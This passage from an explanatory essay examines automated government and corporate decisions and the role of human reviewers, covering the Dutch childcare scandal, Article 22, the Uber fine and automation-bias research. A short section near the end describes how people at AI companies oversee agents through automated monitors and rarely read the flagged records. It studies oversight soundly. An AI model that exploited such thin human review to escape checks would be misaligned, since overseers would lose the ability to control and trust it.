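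The model did not calculate the ruinous debts, although people often describe the affair as an algorithm scandal. The table separates the failures by what would have prevented each one.

| What went wrong | Where the fault lay | Would better software have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| A small gap in the evidence led to repayment of the whole allowance | The law, as the tax office and the courts read it | No |
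| Nobody weighed a family's hardship | The law and its reading | No |
| Officials treated groups of parents as fraudsters | The fraud team's methods | No |
| Foreign nationality made a check more likely | The model, and the people who chose its inputs | Yes |
| Officials could not tell why a file had a high score | The model's design | Yes |

If the tax office had picked files by lottery, foreign parents would have been as likely to be checked as everyone else, but the mother with the €600 gap would still have owed €9,000. If it had reclaimed only what parents could not account for, the biased model would still have wronged people, though mostly with extra checks and smaller bills. The law was the main reason the harm was so severe, and the risk selection influenced who suffered it. In Robodebt, by contrast, the calculation had no basis in the statute.

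The affair also exposes a weakness in Germany's section 35a. Until 2019, the accepted view was that Dutch officials had no discretion over the amount to be repaid, so a legislature with a similar rule could have authorised full automation of the repayments. Reserving discretionary decisions for officials protects unusual cases only if lawmakers have given officials some discretion. Before automating a strict rule, an authority should ask how it affects somebody who breaks it slightly and by accident.

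### Repairing 43,000 cases

In 2020, parliament added a hardship clause to the benefits law and let the tax office reclaim a proportionate amount. Redress has been much slower, because the government again had to choose between a general rule and individual treatment. It began with a rule that every recognised victim would receive at least €30,000 (Rijksoverheid, *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen*, 2026). Parents who had lost more, such as a house or a job, could ask a committee to calculate their actual losses.

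About 9,000 parents were waiting for that committee in March 2026, and the government estimated that the committee would need another 15 years to help them. That is about 50 cases a month. The government therefore asked them to choose one of two quicker routes that pay fixed amounts for types of damage. Parents whose situation does not fit can still request an individual calculation afterwards, but this may produce a lower amount.

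In June 2026, the Council of State found that decisions on actual damage had come to a standstill and that fining the benefits office for delays made things worse. Blik op Nieuws' *Rechtbank legt dwangsommen op aan Dienst Toeslagen voor te trage hersteloperatie* reports that a lower court refused to follow that finding, because parents cannot enforce a ruling without penalties. In the autumn, the government was at risk of missing its goal of making every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. The foundation that most parents choose was handling about 300 requests a month but needed to handle 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*.

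Enneking (2026) reports in *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* that a bill sent to parliament in October 2026 would set clearer steps and deadlines for the support that municipalities give to parents. This does not make individual treatment a mistake, but such treatment has drawbacks, and some of them fall on the people waiting in the queue.

### The right to be an exception

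A rule learned from data can have exceptions that nobody wrote down. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, argue that a decision-maker should not presume that such a rule suits a particular person, however accurate it is on average. The decision-maker may inflict harm only after taking enough care to rule out that the person is an exception, and more serious harm requires more care.

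Exceptions arise for several reasons. A childcare office, for example, may have few records of self-employed parents, so its software learns little about them. The model may be too simple to capture how irregular hours affect costs. The office may have trained it on data from one city and used it in another. Or the file may lack the fact that distinguishes an honest parent from a dishonest one.

Cen and Raghavan ask the decider to consider three things:

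1. **Harm.** How badly could each possible outcome hurt the person?
2. **Individualization.** How much relevant information about this person does the rule use?
3. **Uncertainty.** How unsure is the prediction, and does that doubt affect the decision, or at least reach the human who makes it?

They include uncertainty because more information does not always help. If a hospital compares a patient with earlier patients of the same age, it may find thousands, but if it also matches her weight in every year of her life, it may find none. Some uncertainty will remain whatever the hospital collects, because the future is partly undetermined. In their extreme example, the state decides at birth whether to lock someone up for life as a future murderer, which no information available then could justify.

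The right does not depend on proving a mistake, which is often impossible. For example, a defendant whom a judge keeps in jail can never show that he would have come to court. A judge who sentenced people by tossing a coin would violate the right even when the sentence was correct, while a careful decision-maker can respect the right and still be wrong.

To enforce it, Cen and Raghavan suggest a three-stage contest. First, the person shows that the decider neglected harm, individualization or uncertainty. The decider can reply that doing better would take excessive resources or do disproportionate harm to others. The person can then propose a better procedure that avoids those problems. This moves much of the burden of proof to the organisation, which knows far more about its software than an applicant does.

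The proposal leaves how to measure harm to other work, and it is hard to apply when both outcomes hurt somebody, as when a defendant may be dangerous. It also covers only rules that software derives from data, so it would have applied to the Dutch risk model but hardly to the repayment rule, which lawmakers wrote. It would hardly help the carer either, because the software makes no wrong prediction about her. She needs equity in Aristotle's sense, from someone who knows what the permit rule is for.

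### Deferral as a calculation

An office that wants to treat some cases individually has to find them among thousands of ordinary ones. C. K. Chow solved a version of this problem for machines that read printed characters, in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Under his rule, the machine gives its most likely answer unless the chance of error is above a threshold, in which case it rejects the character. The threshold depends on how serious an error is compared with a rejection.

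Suppose a wrong decision costs 1,000 and a review by a clerk who never makes mistakes costs 50. If the software has a probability p of being wrong about a case, letting it decide has an expected cost of 1,000p. Review is cheaper when 1,000p is more than 50, so the software should refer every case with an error probability above 5% to the clerk.

A clerk who errs in 3% of cases adds an expected 30 to the cost of a review, which makes 80. The threshold rises to 8%. In general, the software should defer when

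p > (cost of a review / cost of an error) + the reviewer's error rate.

Suppose an office has 1,000 applications, of which 900 are ordinary and 100 are difficult. The software has a 1% chance of being wrong about each ordinary application and a 20% chance of being wrong about each difficult one. The clerk gets 3% of each kind wrong.

| Arrangement | Cost of reviews | Expected cost of errors | Total |
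|---|---|---|---|
| Software decides everything | 0 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| Clerk reviews everything | 50,000 | 30,000 | 80,000 |
| Software defers the 100 difficult cases | 5,000 | 12,000 | 17,000 |

Deferral works better here than full automation or full review because the clerk and the software each handle the cases they are better at. Full review even produces slightly more errors than full automation, since the clerk is worse than the software on ordinary files.

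Chow's rule depends only on the model's uncertainty, but a case that is hard for software may be just as hard for a clerk. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel, in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), therefore train a model to take account of the person who will receive the deferred cases. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag add "pass this to the expert" to the answers a model can choose. They train the model on records that contain both the correct answers and the expert's, so that it learns when to choose this option.

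Suppose the software errs in 10% of applications from students and 10% of those from self-employed people, while the clerk errs in 2% and 12%. With the same costs, the software should refer applications to the clerk when its error rate is above 7% for students and 17% for the self-employed. It should therefore refer the students' applications and decide the others itself, even though it is equally likely to be wrong about both.

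These methods need a good record of the expert's decisions, and the record goes out of date when the clerk leaves. They also need correct answers to learn from. If past clerks refused every carer and the office files those refusals as correct, the model will learn to refuse carers with high confidence.

### Confident about the wrong cases

All these calculations require the true probability of an error, which software can only estimate. The estimate is least reliable for cases unlike any in the training data, and those cases most need a human.

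Matthias Hein, Maksym Andriushchenko and Julian Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that a common type of neural network gives almost any input high confidence once that input is moved far enough from the training data. Yucen Lily Li and colleagues explain a related problem in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025). A program trained only to tell cats from dogs learns features that separate the two. If it is given a picture of an aeroplane with some feature that it associates with dogs, it may label the picture a dog with high confidence. That confidence reflects only the choice between cat and dog, because the program was not trained to detect pictures that show neither.

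Language models have a similar weakness. *AbstentionBench* (2025), by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, tested 20 models on questions that they should have declined to answer, for example because essential information was missing. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Additional training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at declining, on average. Newer models may do better, and benchmark questions differ from the cases a benefits office handles, but an office should not assume that a more capable model will be better at recognising when to ask for help.

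The carer's case is harder still, because her file looks ordinary. Suppose the permit program refuses 1,000 people who are not on the register, and five of them are carers whom the council would want to accept. Even an accurate estimate of the error probability would be 0.5%, far below the 8% threshold. Reviewing all 1,000 refusals would cost 50,000, before counting the clerk's own mistakes, and would prevent at most 5,000 in harm.

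The relevant fact isn't in the file, so better software cannot find the carers, but the office could add a question to the form. Suppose it asks, "Do you live in the zone for a reason that the register does not show?", and 20 of the 1,000 answer yes, including four of the five carers. The error probability in this group is 20%, so the office should review all 20. With a clerk who errs 3% of the time, this costs 1,600, compared with 4,000 for leaving the refusals in place. The fifth carer would still be refused. Random checks of refusals might eventually reveal cases like hers, which is a good reason to keep them even when each check looks like a waste of money.

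### Favouritism and inconsistency

Officials who can make exceptions can use that power to favour their friends. Even honest officials may favour applicants who write well, have a lawyer or remind them of themselves. The German welfare offices used this discretion when they gave worse answers to people with foreign names. Two carers in identical circumstances may also get different answers from different clerks. Schauer defends rules partly because of such risks, since a rule that is sometimes wrong can do less damage than officials who are often wrong when they use their own judgment.

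Many American legislatures introduced mandatory minimum sentences to make punishment fairer and more predictable. Cen and Raghavan describe how this moved power from judges to prosecutors, who could threaten a charge with a heavy fixed sentence to obtain a guilty plea. Where murder carried an automatic death sentence, some juries refused to convict. Some of the judges' discretion had therefore moved to prosecutors and juries, who did not have to give reasons for using it. In 1976, the Supreme Court ruled that a court must consider the individual offender before imposing a death sentence.

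That weakens the objection but doesn't answer it, because the council can do better than trust each clerk's judgement. It can require a written reason for each exception, have a second person check it, and publish the reasons without names. It can also require each exception to apply to everyone in the same position, including the carer who didn't think to ask. Software is good at finding these people, since it can search past refusals for similar cases within minutes.

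How much room to leave for exceptions should also depend on who loses by them. If the tax office lets a mother keep most of her allowance despite a missing receipt, the treasury bears the cost. If a clerk gives the carer one of the last forty parking spaces, a nurse or a family loses it, so the clerk needs a stronger reason. If the office makes the same exception for a dozen carers in a year, the councillors should change the rule. The program can then handle those cases too.

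## Does adding a human reviewer meet these criteria?

A clerk who reads the carer's letter could give her the permit that the rule denies her. In the hope of results like this, most schemes respond to a bad grade by requiring a human reviewer, as Canada's directive does from Level III upwards. In principle, a reviewer with the final say can answer for the decision, stop it in time, listen to the person, weigh values and notice an exception. But the reviewer already has the machine's answer on the screen and often has very little time.

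### Who counts as a human under Article 22?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

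Under 2018 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if a clerk only clicks "approve", because that is a token gesture. Meaningful human involvement, as lawyers call it, requires a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole in Article 22, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, nobody would owe the woman an explanation, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have decided anything.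 The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition, so an organisation needs an exception even if nobody objects. In a 2025 case about another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, it added that the person must get an intelligible explanation of how the agency used their data, and that a formula alone is not enough.

The judges did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score. If a bank's staff refuse 98% of applicants with low scores, they may be following the score blindly, or the score may be accurate. To tell which, an observer would need to know what the staff do when other evidence contradicts the score.

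Software may also choose which cases a human sees. For example, it may sort tax returns into those an official checks and those it assesses by itself. According to official advice published by the Eerste Kamer (2024), the upper house of the Dutch parliament, this sorting is already a decision based on profiling. The advice adds that if an authority automatically stores or shares such a risk selection for other uses, without meaningful human intervention, the effect on the person will quickly be significant, and the authority needs a specific law with safeguards. An office that sets a threshold for deferring cases to a human therefore can't treat it as a purely technical setting.

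The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, separately from the amendment that postponed the AI Act's duties. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the proposal would turn the individual right into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions, and would let them automate even if a human could have made the decision. This second change would make the contract exception easier to use. The change to Article 22 was still only a proposal in August 2026.

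### Before, during or after the decision

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them while they run. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera, two people generally have to confirm a match separately. Article 14 does not otherwise require anyone to approve each decision.

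In Britain, human review now largely comes after the decision. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, organisations may generally automate significant decisions if they inform the person, let them make representations, and let them obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far profiling determined the decision. Ministers can specify by regulation which arrangements count as meaningful involvement. The intelligence services have a looser test, which requires only that a human had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision.

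The law firm Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) describes the British framework as more permissive than the EU's. A company in Britain can rely on its own legitimate interests, while one in the EU needs a contract, a law or consent. The main disadvantage is for people who need a review quickly, because the decision may already have taken effect when they ask for one. They also have to know they can ask. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2026 that nearly two in five people in the Netherlands did not know they had a right to human intervention, according to PPC Land.

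California's privacy rules, which apply to businesses using automated systems for significant decisions from January 2027, have the clearest test. A human is involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision on that basis. A qualified person who approves the output without analysing it therefore doesn't pass. But a business that passes avoids the duties attached to automated decisions, which gives it a reason to overstate how well its reviewers meet the test. SB 947, signed in September 2026, limits how far Californian employers may rely on software alone to discipline or dismiss workers. Colorado's SB 26-189, also from 2026, provides for human review after an adverse decision.

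| Law | When the human takes part | What the human needs |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Before the decision, or on request if an exception applies | Authority and competence to change the result, and all relevant data |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | While the system runs | An understanding of its limits, awareness of automation bias, and a way to override or stop it |
| UK Act of 2025 | Mostly after the decision, on request | "Meaningful" involvement, which ministers can define |
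| California's privacy rules | Before the decision | Skill in reading the output, analysis of all relevant information, and authority |

### The Uber fine

On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026) summarises the decision. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers who were flagged for suspected fraud or had low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were closed. The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, and the AP handled it because Uber's European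 headquarters are in the Netherlands.

According to the AP, humans did nothing before the accounts closed. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in the decision-making process. In a Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling writes that the fraud suspicions included unnecessary detours and trips that drivers accepted without intending to complete them. Uber disputes some of the facts. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated a permanent deactivation. It also said that its policies include human reviews and ways to dispute a suspension, and that low ratings led to only 126 deactivations in Europe in 2021.

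Reopening an account does not restore a weekend's lost fares, which weakens the argument about brief suspensions. A dispute procedure that starts after the income stops is a remedy, but it does not make the original decision a human one. According to Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making*, a lawyers' commentary, the AP also required a review to be effective and able to change the outcome, and did not find that Uber's met this standard. Uber has appealed, and the courts may still accept its version, particularly on permanent deactivations, where the two sides directly contradict each other.

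An earlier case against Uber involved human reviewers. Uber had deactivated several drivers for alleged fraud, and WageIndicator's case summary *April 2023* notes that there was no personal contact with them. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected Uber's argument that it had a human in the loop and found that the reviews were only a symbolic act, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Uber lost the later case, subject to appeal, because it had no reviewers at the decisive moment.

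In a class action described in Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, the claimants allege that the software that offers and assigns rides also breaks the ban, because it determines which rides and income drivers can get. If they are right, requiring human approval before each decision would not solve the problem, since nobody could approve every ride while the passenger waits. One ride is worth little, but thousands of them make up a driver's wage, so a reviewer would have to look at the pattern of allocations.

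### Do reviewers notice wrong advice?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, and that the requirement makes faulty algorithms look acceptable. He proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. His demand is reasonable, though the evidence is more mixed than his conclusion suggests.

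In the most encouraging study, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova examined a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a tool scores calls by risk and call workers decide which to investigate. A technical fault made the tool display wrong scores in some cases. The workers were less likely to follow the tool in those cases, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, but they had heard the caller's account and could look at the family's records. The study covered a single office whose staff had previously screened calls without the tool, so it does not show what a newcomer would do.

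Even experienced human reviewers can fail to correct an automated system's mistakes. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestions were right, about 80% of the readings were correct at every level of experience. When they were wrong, inexperienced radiologists got about 20% right and very experienced ones about 46%.

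Training doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases and advice from a language model to 44 doctors who had each had 20 hours of training in AI. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on diagnosis, compared with 85% for those who received sound advice. The trial was small and used invented cases, but most laws would accept these doctors as competent reviewers.

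Reviewers are also supposed to prevent discrimination. The EU's Joint Research Centre tested this with about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a discriminatory system. They were equally likely to follow either system. Decisions made without AI were not neutral either, because people brought their own prejudices. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose candidates for 16 kinds of job. Without advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates about equally often. When the advice was severely biased, they followed it in up to about 90% of cases.

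### Are reviewers right when they disagree?

A reviewer who often overrides the machine is not necessarily a good one. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so they estimated this from differences between judges. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and to overreact less to striking events.

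The average judge's overrides therefore added mistakes, but abolishing overrides would also have removed the good ones. A court could instead track each judge's results, which few courts do. However, the measure counts only whether defendants misbehave. A judge who releases a single mother to keep her children out of care may be making a defensible value judgement and still score worse.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2025) analyses a randomised experiment in Wisconsin, with results more favourable to judges. The judge received a risk assessment in a randomly chosen half of the cases. The assessment did not make the bail decisions more accurate, and replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them worse. The two studies used different tools, courts and methods, so neither supports a general claim that judges or algorithms are better.

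Hotline workers in Allegheny County also reduced a racial gap that the tool would have produced. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues reported in 2022 that the tool alone would have selected Black children for investigation at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. Interviews suggested that the workers had looked at the whole case and allowed for factors the tool could not take into account, though the smaller gap does not prove that each decision was right.

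The broadest evidence is a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), which covers 106 experiments with 370 measured effects. On average, combinations did better than humans alone but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. The latter difference was small but meaningful, at 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, with signs of gains in content creation. Combinations tended to gain when the humans were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023. As software improves, adding a human will presumably lower accuracy on more tasks.

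### How a reviewer can add errors

Arithmetic explains much of this result. Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions, and a reviewer corrects 60% of its errors but overturns 2% of its correct decisions.

| Software's error rate | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Correct decisions overturned | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 600 | 180 | 580 |
| 1% | 100 | 60 | 198 | 238 |
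| 0.1% | 10 | 6 | 200 | 204 |

The same reviewer nearly halves the errors of poor software and more than doubles those of good software. In general, review reduces the number of errors only if

error rate × share of errors corrected > (1 − error rate) × share of correct decisions overturned.

For this reviewer, the two sides are equal at an error rate of about 3.2%. Below that rate, the office should improve the reviewer or show them fewer cases. It could send them only refusals, as in the home-care example, or divide the work differently from the start.

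A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening took the last approach with more than 100,000 women. For half of them, software sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas. For the other half, two radiologists read every scan as usual. Screening with AI detected 29% more cancers, with 44% fewer readings by radiologists. Because neither group relied on software alone, the trial does not show how much the radiologists contributed. But it shows that people and software can work well together when the hospital decides in advance where human attention is most useful.

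### Why people follow the machine

Automation bias leads people to overlook problems that the machine does not report and to follow wrong instructions that they could have checked. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found both mistakes in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), in which students monitored a simulated flight. Students with an automated aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to report, while students who had only the instruments responded to 97% of them. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, most students followed it even though the instruments contradicted it.

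Part of the explanation is that checking takes effort and rarely finds an error. A clerk who reviews 80 files a day from software that errs once in a thousand files will meet an error about every 12 working days. After months of agreeing with the software, it is sensible in a narrow way for the clerk to stop looking. The clerk also gets hardly any practice at recognising errors.

The EDPS also notes that operators may be reluctant to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later turns out to be right. An official who rejects good advice has to explain why, whereas she can point to the software if she follows bad advice. This is the opposite of the moral crumple zone, where the operator takes the blame after an accident, but the same employee can face both risks.

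A reviewer who is short of time has little choice but to accept the system's decision, even if willing to question it. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the category but did so in only about 0.6% of cases. Their reported reasons included lack of time, fear of their supervisors and trust in the software's objectivity. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said that the process sped up payments and took place after treatment, but neither point would make 1.2 seconds long enough to read a patient's file.

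Still, automation bias does not always occur. In three experiments in the Netherlands, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that people did not follow an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, participants were more willing to accept advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. This pattern did not appear among 1,345 civil servants surveyed soon after the childcare benefits scandal, perhaps because the scandal had made them more alert.

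The design of the screen also affects how well a reviewer catches the system's mistakes. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people relied less on wrong advice when the design made them think first, for example by having them make their own choice before seeing the machine's. Participants liked these designs least, so an office that chooses its software by staff satisfaction will probably get a worse safeguard.

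### What a reviewer needs for each criterion

A reviewer needs control to be accountable. The AP's draft guidance from 2025 says that reviewers must have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and must use it when warranted, according to PPC Land. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, adds the authority to stop the whole system without fear of reprisal. Without that authority, a clerk could have corrected Robodebt's errors only one file at a time, across hundreds of thousands of files. The EDPS also suggests recording every override and investigating the causes of failures instead of looking for a scapegoat.

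The checklist suggests override frequency as a possible performance indicator. This is useful as a warning sign but would be a bad target, since reviewers could meet it by overturning good decisions. A better indicator is how many planted errors they find. The EDPS recommends inserting such errors regularly, as long as they don't affect real people, and testing how well staff decide without the system. Planted errors also give reviewers practice at catching mistakes, which they rarely get when the software is accurate.

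Decisions that could cause irreversible harm need review before they take effect, with enough staff to do it. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 people a week and a proper review takes 20 minutes. The reviews would take about 333 hours a week, which is full-time work for about 11 reviewers if each spends 30 hours a week on files. With one reviewer, each file would get less than two minutes. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during review, and more than one independent reviewer for decisions with a high impact on people's rights. If two independent reviewers each miss 40% of errors, only 16% of errors will get past both. But if both start from the same recommendation on the screen, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second may catch almost no errors that the first missed.

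Urgent cases need a different arrangement, because Uber can't leave an account open until Monday if the driver really is defrauding passengers. It could suspend the account at once, have someone review the case the same day, and compensate the driver for lost fares if the suspicion was wrong. This might still count as an automated decision under Article 22, but it would harm the driver much less.

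A reviewer can give the person a hearing only if the reviewer has the person's statement before deciding and is free to act on it. Uber's reviewers in the Amsterdam case never spoke to the drivers, so they could not learn that a detour was due to a closed road. The British right to make representations gives people a chance to make such a statement, but only if they know about the decision and can describe what went wrong. If dignity requires someone to take moral responsibility for the decision, the reviewer also has to judge the case themselves, which someone whose task is to look for software errors may never do.

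A reviewer needs the authority to weigh values, which more training won't provide. The EDPS recommends training in ethical decision-making and a documented tie-breaker for disagreements between reviewers, or between a reviewer and a highly confident system. A tie-breaker determines whose decision is final, but not whether night nurses should come before families. The clerk should apply the council's order of priority, if there is one, and report cases where it seems wrong. A clerk who chooses an order because the council hasn't set one is making policy without authority, and two clerks may make opposite policies.

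To recognise exceptions, the reviewer needs information from outside the file. The hotline workers had the caller's account, and the best bail judges seemed to use facts that the algorithm lacked. A clerk who sees only the carer's register entry will confirm the refusal however carefully she reads it. The EDPS recommends hiding sensitive data that reviewers don't strictly need. This protects privacy and may reduce prejudice, but it could also hide the illness that explains why the carer lives there. The office could hide such details at first and let the reviewer open them if the applicant mentions them. The EDPS also wants screens to display confidence scores. In a case like the carer's, the score may be high for the wrong reason and discourage the reviewer from asking questions.

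A reviewer with all of this is expensive, so one should be used only where the criteria require it. A reviewer also cannot make up for a bad system. The EDPS advises against deploying a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm.

### Approvers inside AI companies

The developers of the most advanced AI now face the same difficulty, because AI agents write and check much of their work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, estimates from company disclosures that automated monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week. People review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, after other software has filtered and summarised them. The reviewers therefore see mostly what the software has selected, which makes such a small sample less informative. The report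 warns that people faced with this volume must either rubber-stamp the agents' work or hand the review to more agents.

People still set the general direction of research and make the major decisions, such as whether to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues want American policymakers to set a minimum standard of transparency before that changes. Under their proposal, companies would disclose which decisions they reserve for humans and how they check that the people approving them judge for themselves. The second disclosure is more useful, because a company can reserve every important decision for a human who always agrees with the machine. Approval rates alone would not reveal this, because the proposals might all deserve approval. A company could plant a few seriously flawed proposals and publish how many its approvers reject, though approvers who expect such tests may read more carefully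 than usual. It could also have approvers write down their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation.

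## What happens when the criteria conflict?

Improving a decision on one criterion can make it worse on another, and the organisation then has to choose between them. For example, a reviewer who takes the time to hear each applicant keeps the others waiting. Some of these conflicts arise almost everywhere organisations automate decisions.

### Where the criteria pull apart

A strict rule makes accountability easier, because anyone can compare a decision with the rule, but it leaves no room for exceptions. Dutch officials could cite the statute for every childcare debt, including those that ruined families over a missing receipt. Canada's immigration department faced a milder version of this choice with its software for sorting visitor visa applications. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside reviewers recommended trying more complex models, such as neural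 networks. These might have coped better with unusual applications, but the department kept its decision tree, a series of simple questions that a person can follow, because the alternatives would be harder to explain.

An emergency action can be both irreversible and too urgent for a human to approve. Ivanov's test for leaving humans out of the loop is inconclusive here, because braking is quick and standardised, but a mistake can kill. In the 2018 Uber accident in Arizona, the car's software determined little more than a second before impact that it needed to brake hard, according to the National Transportation Safety Board. Uber had disabled emergency braking to avoid erratic manoeuvres, and the software did not alert the operator. Uber's worry was reasonable, since a car that brakes hard for a plastic bag can cause a crash behind it. But developers should deal with that risk during testing,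 because nobody can review the decision on the road.

A decision can also be easy to reverse and still demeaning. In 2016, New Zealand's online passport service rejected a photograph of Richard Lee, a student of Asian descent, because its software wrongly registered his eyes as closed. Lee told Reuters that he got his passport in the end and had no hard feelings. An assessor who looked only at reversibility would have found no problem. But a public service that repeatedly tells people of one ancestry that their open eyes are closed treats them as faulty applicants, even if some of them are not offended.

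Giving people a hearing takes time, and the delay can harm them. The Auditor General of Canada's *Processing Applications for Permanent Residence* (2023) reports that some refugees abroad waited longer because officers could not hold interviews in remote or dangerous places. The people who most needed a quick decision could therefore be the hardest to interview. Some offices responded by using screening tools to identify who needed an interview, or by holding interviews online. Interviews were not the only cause of delay. Refugee applications sat untouched for 15 to 20 months on average before anyone prepared them for a first assessment, and the government also limited admissions.

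Individual discretion can conflict with equal treatment. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), the legal scholars Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared American asylum decisions. One judge in the Miami immigration court granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another granted it to 88%. The applicants are unlikely to have differed that much. Software could have applied the same standard to all of them, but consistency alone doesn't show which judge was closer to the law.

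### Three ways to combine the grades

In this invented example, an assessor grades four automated decisions on each criterion, from 0 (no concern) to 4 (grave concern). Another assessor might choose different grades.

| Decision | Accountability | Irreversibility | Dignity | Value conflict | Exceptions | Sum | Worst grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking fine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
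| Automatic braking | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Benefit suspension | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Rejection of job applicants | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 3 |

If the assessor adds up the grades, job rejections are the greatest concern and face the tightest restrictions, but if only the worst grade counts, braking takes their place. A rule requiring human approval whenever irreversibility reaches 3 would apply only to braking, where waiting for approval would kill people.

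The sum hides the 4 for braking among lower grades, just as Canada's points total can hide a grave effect. It also gives every criterion the same weight, which is a value judgement, though it looks neutral. If the assessor counts irreversibility three times, braking rises to 16, job rejections to 15 and benefit suspensions to 14, so braking moves from third place to first. The sum can also count one problem twice. An employer that never lets applicants explain a career gap may get bad grades for both dignity and exceptions, although a single change to the form would improve both.

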